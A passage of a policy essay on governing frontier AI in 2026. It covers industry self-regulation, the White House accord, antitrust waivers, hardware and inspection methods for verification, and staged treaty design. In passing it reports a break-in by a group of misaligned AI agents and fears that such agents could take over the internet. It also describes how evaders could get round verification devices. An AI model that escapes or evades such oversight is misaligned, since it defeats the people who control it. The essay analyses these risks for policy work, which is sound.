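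Amodei wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. The request may have grown. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

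OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, did not think the three companies needed a waiver to coordinate on safety, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He and Amodei may have had different kinds of coordination in mind, because Amodei also wanted to limit the rate of progress. The legality of such limits was still disputed in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether an agreement to slow a rollout was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

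An exemption would not remove the other obstacles. Each company fears that its rivals would use a delay to overtake it, and none can see what the others are training. Suppose a three-month delay is worth 4 to a company if its rival also delays, because both get time to fix their models, but costs it 6 if the rival carries on. If *q* is the chance that the rival keeps its word, the delay is worthwhile when

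**4*q* > 6(1 − *q*)**

which means when *q* is above 0.6. A company that puts the chance at 0.4 will carry on, even though both would be better off delaying together.

This is a good argument for starting with process. If outside evaluators could raise *q* from 0.4 to 0.7, they would make a limit possible without changing what either company wants. But they would not help if one company preferred to keep racing even when its rival stopped.

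### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. These included looking for dangerous weaknesses in their models before release and protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model. Nine more companies signed later. Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safety research and information sharing. Amazon and Meta joined it in 2024.

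*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and graded all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

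These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well but kept quiet about it would have scored badly. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, so the low scores may understate what some companies did. But the public could not tell undisclosed good security from poor security, because nobody had the job of monitoring the commitments. Wang and colleagues called the lack of monitoring a key design flaw, and added that the commitments were often worded too vaguely to show what would count as keeping them.

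The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, each at least 60 per cent. Membership may have helped, for example by giving safety staff a place to compare methods. It is at least as likely that companies with large safety teams were more willing to join and had more to disclose.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that came closer to a limit. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, stating which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below the thresholds it had set. Four more companies signed later.

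The ministers at the same summit never produced their shared thresholds, but many of the companies published policies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies in 2025. The companies had an easier task, since each could write its policy without anyone else's consent. Some were still late, including xAI, which had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and published a finished version that August.

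*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Companies generally did not specify the capability level at which they would pause development, which is the part of a framework that could work as a limit.

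Anthropic had gone further than most by pledging in its 2023 policy to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It replaced that policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change supports the developers' claim that caution is hard to sustain alone. It also means that a government relying on the old pledge would have lost its protection when competition intensified, which is probably when it would have needed it most.

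The voluntary frameworks led to a binding rule. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a promise like the one made in Seoul is now a legal duty there. But this is momentum only towards a duty to have a process, because the company still writes the framework and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic had written one framework for the California law and kept a separate policy "for real".

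### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet. He argued that companies did not need to stop training models, but should take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm that they had done so.

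His plan had three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team from outside the company ongoing access like an employee's, so that it can check safety practices and report incidents.
- **Coordination among companies in democratic countries.** They agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle.
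- **Global cooperation.** Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. Amodei called them the key to verifying any later promise and compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. OpenAI then made the same commitment. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. According to thezvi, though, the companies were not giving them an employee's full access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators cannot tell a rival whether a training method is safe if they cannot see it, which weakens the case for relying on them to support a shared limit.

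### A standards body without a government

The three leading companies had been discussing a joint body before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, had proposed a US-backed version in July. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September, in a statement covered by The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) then reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. They tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

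*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), which summarises The Information's anonymous sources, gives the most detailed account of why the government is absent. The White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

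If that account is right, officials used a procedural task for companies as a reason to delay their own decision. This is some of the better evidence of substitution among developers, though the order was already in trouble before anyone assigned the task. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was also sceptical and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new institution. Dimitrov made much the same complaint about the UN's forest body.

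The planned body could still be useful. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, which could fix the vagueness Wang and colleagues found. Its founders have not decided who must join or whether it will test models itself. They do not expect it to cover Meta at first.

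The companies modelled their plan on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. But FINRA's powers depend on the state. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency approves its rules. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that nobody had set out the new body's enforcement powers. Without such powers, a company that disliked a standard could ignore it or leave.

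The chemical industry tried self-regulation of this kind after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Its programme, Responsible Care, had shared principles, but in its early years it had no penalties for members that ignored them. Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied American chemical firms from 1987 to 1996 and found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Poor performers may have joined for the reputation. An AI standards body could attract members for the same reason unless it can expel them.

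### The White House accord and its dates

On 29 September Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor would make its own assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board would oversee the arrangement.

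These promises are partly substantive, since a company that hires an auditor and acts on the findings changes how it works. But they do not set a level of risk at which a company must hold back a model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that they also did not create a common auditor or choose a single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves".

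The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quoted the accord's statement that, as the technology changes, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Nobody is required to propose such a law, and the statement sets no deadline.

The companies met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and set dates for some of their promises. The table summarises the White House statement that CNA (2026) quoted.

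| Date | What the companies agreed to | What the statement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | What the auditor may see and publish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls against models entering systems in unexpected ways | How good the controls must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Whether the minimum is the same for every company |
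| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance | What happens if it finds a failure |

This accord is better designed than the Seoul ministers' promise, because each named company has to produce something within two months. A journalist can ask Meta on 1 January who its auditor is. The accord is still "nonbinding", according to Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company that misses a date risks embarrassment but no legal penalty under the accord.

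### Proposals for actual limits

Three days before that meeting, Anthropic and OpenAI had each called for something much stronger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI, and a general rule for pacing the frontier.

According to Common Dreams (2026), the government could block a model that independent testers found unsafe. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and it would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. These would be substantive limits, and they would bind companies that never signed the accord.

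On the same day, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote a memo about how far AI should be allowed to surpass people. They wanted shared limits on this gap, according to an Axios story republished by Ya Libnan, and companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding.

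| Measure | Who is acting | In effect in early December 2026 | Still planned or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, each by its own promise | Evaluators at work, with less access than promised | A legal duty for all frontier developers |
| Delay to Anthropic's next model | Anthropic alone | The first stage of training put back by at least six weeks | A waiting period for every company |
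| Standards body | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together | Talks | Launch, membership and penalties |
| White House accord | Six companies together | Signed promises without legal force | Auditors, controls and board reviews, due by the end of January |
| Amodei's five principles | Anthropic's chief executive | Some voluntary steps at Anthropic | Legislation |
| Altman and Brockman's thresholds | OpenAI's co-founders | No shared threshold | Limits on how far AI may surpass people |

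Only one measure in the table has held back a model, and a company took it alone. Competition law helps explain this, because a company can delay its own product but may not be allowed to promise a rival that it will. A unilateral delay is also easy to reverse, as Anthropic's old pause pledge was. The company has said it hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time.

### Does self-regulation weaken support for a law?

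In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran experiments to test whether companies' voluntary programmes to limit their own pollution reduce support for stricter government regulation among voters, activists and government officials. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

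Unlike the green-energy nudge, this mild measure came from the companies that a law would restrict. The results suggest that the accord is more likely than the standards body to weaken demand for a law. The standards body's three founders have asked for regulation. The accord also includes Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders opposed regulation, so a legislator could easily think the whole industry has accepted its responsibilities. Zuckerberg said the accord should give people "more confidence" in the technology.

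If Congress was never likely to pass a strict law, a modest programme that companies follow is an improvement, even if it weakens support for legislation. But companies may follow it only while they fear a stricter law. In 2000 the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found that toxic emissions had fallen faster in American states where more people belonged to environmental groups. They took this as a sign that firms cut pollution to head off regulation. If so, an accord that calmed the public would also remove part of companies' reason for keeping it.

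So far the accord seems to have had only a small calming effect on AI policy. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the Axios story reported no new laws and no real enforcement. But the two leading signatories were pressing harder for legislation than before, and members of Congress were still promoting a ban. New incidents and warnings from employees may have kept up the pressure for legislation, and nobody can say how much stronger that pressure would have been without the accord.

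### Whom would shared standards protect?

Developers mainly argue that a shared standard protects the cautious company. If Anthropic and OpenAI must both spend two more months testing a model, neither loses customers by being careful. In his September essay, Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage.

He also thinks competition can spread good practices without a rule, because customers and talented recruits prefer responsible companies and rivals then copy those companies. OpenAI's matching promise on embedded evaluators fits this argument. But an evaluator is a much smaller burden on a company than a pause, and Anthropic weakened its pause pledge. He wrote in his second essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

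David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules against their competitors. Axios quoted his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while companies making many small custom models cannot. For example, if audits and reports cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.05 per cent of revenue at a company earning $40 billion and two-thirds of revenue at one earning $30 million.

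The objection is serious if the rules cover small models. It is much weaker if they apply only above a high threshold of capability or computing power, because few start-ups can afford to train a frontier model. But a high threshold would exempt smaller open models, and someone could download one, remove its safeguards and use it for an attack.

A private standards body deserves more suspicion than a law on this point because its founders would help decide which models need evaluation. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies" protected by an antitrust waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported similar doubts among legislators and other small companies.

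In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to attend a fire-safety association's meeting and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its building code. The plastic proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that competition law applied to the steel companies' conduct. An overly broad waiver of competition law could remove this kind of remedy in AI.

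Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said Amodei's waiting periods were too short to prevent progress from accelerating dramatically.

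Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, made the more fundamental objection that approving models one at a time cannot work because nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model may pose later. Companies, they argued, would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If Westover and Sheffield are right, the accord's auditors would have the same problem, since even a careful audit of an unreliable test can pass a dangerous model. If tests improve, auditors and evaluators could provide the evidence needed for a limit.

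Amodei says a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz asked whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant country. If so, his main disagreement with the critics is about verification and China. If not, they disagree about the danger itself, and better inspections would not settle that disagreement.

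Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. According to Common Dreams, he said that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models unless they posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Amodei says he will make legislation one of his top priorities and wants states to remain free to adopt stronger rules. Bullock suggested that someone write the bill Amodei described and ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the text.

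## How can a first agreement be written so that it leads to a second?

Bullock's idea of showing Anthropic a written text and asking whether the company supports it would also work on governments. Negotiators can write clauses into a first agreement that make the later dispute harder to avoid. Each clause has a drawback, and a government that doesn't want limits will usually notice it before signing.

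### Deadlines and expiry dates

A deadline puts pressure on negotiators only if missing it has consequences. Very little happened when governments missed the dates for the Seoul thresholds and the pandemic annex. Drafters can add a default, a stated result that follows automatically if the deadline is missed. For example, two governments might promise to agree on a safety test for AI models by 30 June, and to use a draft written by independent experts if they miss that date.

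Suppose a reluctant government values having no test at 5, a negotiated test at 3 and the experts' draft at 2. Once it has signed the first agreement, it does better to negotiate than to stall, because stalling leaves it with the experts' draft. But if it does not sign, it faces no test at all, so it will sign only if the first agreement brings it other benefits worth more than 2. A default strong enough to produce the second agreement can therefore prevent the first.

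The default also has to be unwelcome to every party whose consent is needed. In their 1994 farm agreement, WTO members promised to start new talks by 2000, and they did. A "peace clause" in the same agreement protected many farm subsidies from legal challenge until the end of 2003. The United States and the European Union had a reason to settle before the clause expired, but farm exporters such as Brazil had a reason to wait. The clause lapsed without a new farm deal.

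An expiry date applies the same pressure to the whole agreement, which ends unless the parties renew it. It also makes signing easier, since parties in Fearon's model bargain less hard over short agreements. The members of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995, countries without nuclear weapons agreed to make it permanent in return for a promise to finish the nuclear test ban by 1996. Negotiators met that deadline, but those countries could no longer use the threat of letting the treaty lapse as leverage.

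An expiry date does not push the parties toward a second agreement when they all prefer to keep following the first informally. The American and Soviet freeze on missile launchers ran out in October 1977, before its replacement was ready, and both governments announced that they would keep observing it. An expiry date does the most harm when the parties do let the agreement lapse, because they lose whatever protection it gave them.

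### Naming the dispute, or setting it aside

If an early text leaves out the main disagreement, officials can later claim that resolving it was never part of their task. At the 2011 climate conference in Durban, governments could not agree on the legal form of their next treaty, so they listed three possibilities, "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force", and promised to finish by 2015. They met the deadline with the Paris Agreement. The vague third option helped India accept the text, but also let governments leave Durban with different ideas of what they had promised. Naming a dispute usually takes time at the start, and it may show that the parties are too far apart to begin.

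A without-prejudice clause states that no party has conceded the disputed point, so the parties can start work before settling it. Seven governments claim parts of Antarctica, and many others do not recognise the claims. The parties to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 agreed that nothing in it would strengthen or weaken anyone's position on the claims. They could then ban military bases and nuclear explosions there and let members inspect one another's stations. A 1991 protocol added a ban on mining.

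The clause worked because governments could keep soldiers out of Antarctica without deciding who owned it. Such a clause is less useful when the next step depends on the question it leaves open, as it now does in the talks on autonomous weapons. Those who want a binding rule also give up more by accepting the clause, because work goes ahead without the concession they were seeking.

### Making one step depend on another

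Delaying signature until a second agreement is finished, as the pandemic agreement does, puts no pressure on a government that can do without the main agreement. It would be better to hold back something the most reluctant party wants, as Western governments did when they delayed the Helsinki conference that Moscow wanted. The drawback is that everyone also has to wait for the parts that are ready.

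A first agreement can include a trigger, which starts talks or changes a rule when a measured event occurs. In a 1936 naval treaty, Britain, France and the United States limited the guns of new battleships to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy did not accept it by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose to 16 inches without another negotiation.

An AI agreement could require its parties to start talks on limits once a developer trains a model with more than a set number of calculations. That threshold would need regular updating. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the calculations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if the threshold stayed at 10²⁶ calculations, a developer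 could match the capability of a 10²⁶-calculation model two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the talks would not start.

Incidents are an even riskier trigger. If talks on limits began after the third reported incident, a government that opposed limits would have a reason not to report the third. An independent test result or a count of large data centres would be harder for one party to suppress.

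Reciprocal steps take effect only when others act, so no government has to restrain itself alone. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. If the Soviet Union had instead promised to stop only when the United States did, it would not have paused alone, but there might have been no pause at all.

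A condition can also give the last party needed to meet it a lot of bargaining power. To enter into force, the Kyoto Protocol needed ratifications from industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States withdrew, the others could not reach that share without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the WTO.

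### Letting a smaller group go ahead

Most of these clauses fail if one government can block the next step, so a first agreement can state in advance that a smaller group may take that step. The EU's treaties allow nine or more members to adopt common rules among themselves when the whole union cannot agree. Most members used this procedure to create a single patent after Spain and Italy objected to its language rules.

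For some members to add a later agreement over others' objections, the original text has to permit it. WTO members can add an agreement among some of them to the organisation's rulebook only by consensus. In 2024, more than 120 members wanted to add one on investment, but India and South Africa blocked it. A government that expects to be outvoted will often resist a clause permitting such additions from the start.

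### Why verification may have to come early

Conditional promises work only if each party can see whether the other has acted. It is easy to check whether a foreign government has published a reporting law, but much harder to check what a developer is training. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that new ways of checking missiles widened the political options towards the end of the Cold War. These methods eventually made possible the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles.

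If governments wait for a political agreement before they develop ways to verify it, they may need several more years before they can check compliance. Harack and colleagues judged that governments cannot yet verify rules on what happens inside data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They answered "maybe" for a system to detect and respond to AI emergencies over the same period. They expected only limited verification of detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons, even after those five years. These judgements already assume that developers can spread training across many small sites and that governments will use AI for secret work.

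*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that has not been through formal peer review, draws on 18 expert interviews and describes six largely separate ways to check compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long several methods would take to develop. *AI Verification* (Harack, April 2026) gives an updated account. The table combines their findings.

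| Method | When it could be ready | What it exposes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | With little preparation, according to Baker and colleagues | Whatever employees know | Staff may stay loyal or lie well |
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Immediately, according to Scher and Thiergart | The inside of data centres | Governments must let them in |
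| Confidential computing, a security feature in some existing AI chips | Now, for commercial models, according to Harack | Only the result of an agreed check | American or Chinese hackers might break it |
| Devices attached near the chips, for example to network cables | Perhaps within months, according to Harack and colleagues | Records of data traffic, for confidential analysis | Cheats could probably get round them until research advances |
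| A tamper-resistant processor added to each existing chip | Designed and tested in under two years, according to Scher and Thiergart | Whether the chip is doing its declared work | Each side must trust the design |
| New features built into chips | After several years, according to Harack and colleagues | The most detailed record of use | Nobody can check a finished advanced chip completely without destroying it |

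The methods that are ready soonest are either intrusive or uncertain. Scher and Thiergart thought whistleblowers and interviews were likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues called their effectiveness unclear. Harack and colleagues did not want an agreement to depend mainly on such methods. The more cautious view seems safer when a government badly wants to break a rule, because it could choose a small, loyal team to do so.

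Some designs reveal much less. Scher and Thiergart described a group of 128 chips connected quickly to one another but very slowly to the outside. The group could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables, but would not need to see any code. But such blunt limits can also slow permitted work.

Harack and colleagues proposed a way to check the work itself without revealing it. Equipment in a developer's data centre would produce a digital fingerprint of the data and code in use. Later the developer would put the data into a separate data centre that the two governments had built and secured together. Computers there would confirm that the fingerprint matched, run the agreed checks and release only the results. In a smaller demonstration, the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and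 Anthropic ran jointly inspected code on private data without showing the data to one another. Harack thought existing technology was probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, and that a fuller system would take a few years.

Even a working device needs a political agreement behind it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expected governments to need an international body that would set an interim standard and oversee production. Rivals that could not agree on one design might put two processors in each device, one made by each side, and have the device lock itself if their outputs differed. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in every thousand, and a cheat had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be

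**1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63**

An early technical body would therefore have work to do before governments agreed on any limit. It should have a budget, access to chips and a date for its first trial, because without them it could become what Dimitrov calls an empty institution.

### MIRI's staged agreement

Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. With two colleagues, they drafted a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. Governments would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 leading chips from 2025 (worth about $500,000) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict some AI research and allow military attacks on forbidden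 projects as a last resort.

Scher and colleagues acknowledged that governments lacked the political will for this, so they described six stages that could lead to it. They called the stages "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to strike first with AI cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. They would also start tracking chips and researching verification. In the second stage, they would open secure channels, tell each other about their most important AI systems once a year, and give notice before very large training runs. Other countries could also start sharing information.

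In the decisive third stage, the two governments negotiate the ban on large training runs and try out verification methods on each other. In the fourth, a wider group of countries brings the treaty into effect. In the last two, governments use the time to solve the safety problems and eventually allow superintelligence under joint controls.

The plan puts verification work at the beginning, where the technical studies suggest it belongs. But it gives no date for any stage and names no event that would move governments from one stage to the next. They could exchange information for ten years and never reach the third stage. The drafters could attach a deadline for negotiations to the easier measure, notice of large training runs, so that it would lapse if talks had not begun by then.

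The draft treaty is more exact about how it would work once in force. A government that received a complaint would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten under the chemical weapons treaty. Members would review the AI treaty every three years, rather than the usual five for nuclear and biological weapons treaties, because AI changes faster. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

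The rule for approving inspections of suspected secret sites could undo much of this. Each inspection would need consensus in the treaty's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either government could therefore block an inspection of itself, unless the council excluded the suspected country from the decision. Under the chemical weapons treaty, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it.

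### Is a staged plan too slow?

Scher and colleagues warned that AI systems might soon do AI research themselves and produce much more capable successors "in months or a few years". They cited forecasts by independent experts that such automation would begin between 2028 and 2033. If automation began early, governments might still be exchanging lists of data centres. Delay also makes the treaty harder to enforce, because more chips spread around the world and developers need fewer of them. The drafters estimated that 10,000 leading chips could already exceed the proposed training limit in little more than a day.

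The main argument for stages is that governments will not accept the full treaty now, so the alternative may be to do nothing. Once they accepted it, they could move quickly. In the drafters' timetable, officials would start monitoring all clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and all those of more than 1,000 by the tenth day, though finding the smallest covered clusters would take two years.

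Political will can also appear suddenly. Baker and colleagues cited the responses to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that severe threats can lead even rivals to cooperate quickly. The UN Security Council ordered every country to stop financing terrorism 17 days after the September attacks. But countries cannot develop and test a monitoring device that quickly, even in a crisis.

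The objection is therefore strongest against a plan in which governments finish each stage before starting the next. Governments could instead start developing the technology that is slow to build from the beginning, even while their political talks cover only incident reports, and agree on the conditions for skipping a stage. If AI becomes dangerous within months, even this will probably be too slow, and governments would have to rely on physical inspections and direct access to data centres.

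### A one-page agreement in two versions

Incident notification shows how much the wording of a first agreement can matter. The clauses below are invented to illustrate what two governments might sign at the end of 2026. They are not the text of the US-China channel, which Bessent said in November was still being set up, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

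| Subject | Weak version | Stronger version | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The parties will consult on serious AI incidents as appropriate. | Each party will notify the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system run from its territory has broken into a network in the other's territory or disrupted essential services there. | A party can break the promise, and the other can show that it did. |
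| Reporting at home | No clause | Each party will require its AI developers to report such incidents to it within 12 hours. The duty begins when both parties have the necessary rules in force. | The government is more likely to know what it has to report. |
| Contact points | The parties will remain in contact through diplomatic channels. | By 1 March 2027, each party will name an office that is open day and night and has a technical specialist on call. | A warning reaches someone who can act on it. |
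| Test exercise | No clause | The parties will hold a joint exercise by 1 June 2027 and another every six months. | They find faults before a real incident. |
| Later talks | The parties may discuss other matters of mutual interest. | By 1 September 2027, the parties will open talks on whether to limit the deployment of models that fail agreed tests. Neither party accepts such a limit by attending. | The main dispute has a name and a date. |
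| Duration | Unlimited | The agreement expires on 31 December 2027 unless each party has presented a written proposal at those talks. | Avoiding the talks has a cost. |

A government could sign the weak version and never send a warning. The stronger version would affect companies, officials and later negotiations, and a government might have a sensible reason to refuse any of its clauses.

A country with many AI agents abroad would expect to send more incident notices than it received, and sending them would be embarrassing. Harack and colleagues noted that the Soviet Union tried to hide the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. Governments still adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September, so embarrassment does not rule out an agreement. The convention covers releases of radiation that could matter for another country's safety, but it lets each government decide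 whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. An AI agreement might need a similar exception for military systems, although that would leave out some of the worst possible incidents.

Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* pointed out that no US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents, and that the White House accord sets no deadline for doing so. Bills on the subject had stalled in Congress, so American negotiators might be unable to promise that the reporting duty would ever begin. The reciprocal wording lets them sign without binding the United States first, but it also lets either legislature postpone the duty by doing nothing.

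Delo reported that several Chinese agencies share authority over AI and that some lack technical skill. Beijing would have to choose one of them as its contact point, and the others might object. The main American testing office has a budget of only $15 million a year, so Washington might have to pay for more specialists.

Realistic exercises could reveal to other governments how slowly a government detects an attack, but without exercises, officials would have to improvise in a real emergency. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war. Two governments could begin with a test exercise about an invented attack on an invented hospital, which they could run without sharing secrets.

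The without-prejudice sentence protects each party's legal position, but attending the later talks would still suggest that limits are a proper subject for negotiation. The Trump administration might refuse to attend for that reason, and China might refuse unless the talks also covered chip controls. "Deployment" also needs a definition, because if it meant only public release, the talks could leave out models that a developer uses internally.

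**Duration.** A government may fairly object that a dispute over limits should not shut down a working emergency line. The threat of expiry would also mainly pressure whichever party valued the warnings more. One compromise, making the contact points and exercises permanent and letting only the rest expire, would preserve the line but weaken the pressure to hold the talks. Requiring written proposals prevents a party from meeting the condition with a brief token meeting, though it could still submit an empty proposal.

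If the other side would not accept the whole package, a negotiator could reasonably give up the expiry clause first and keep the threshold, contact points and exercise, because those would be useful even if no second agreement followed. The date for talks is the next most valuable clause, because without it the agreement would no longer lead toward a second one.

### Questions for any early document

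A negotiator can ask these questions before agreeing to an early document:

- What will an official or a company have to do differently the day after we sign?
- Which disagreement have we postponed, and does the text name it?
- Who has to produce the next draft, and by what date?
- What happens if that date passes, and would any party be glad?
- Can one government block the next step, and may the others take it without that government?
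- Does the party most opposed to limits want anything that the document holds back until later?
- How would we find out that another party had broken its promise, and who is developing the means to check?
- Could AI capabilities make the definitions or the timetable useless before the next meeting?
- If the second agreement never comes, would we still be glad to have signed this one?
- When our own minister announces the document, what will the public wrongly believe we have settled?
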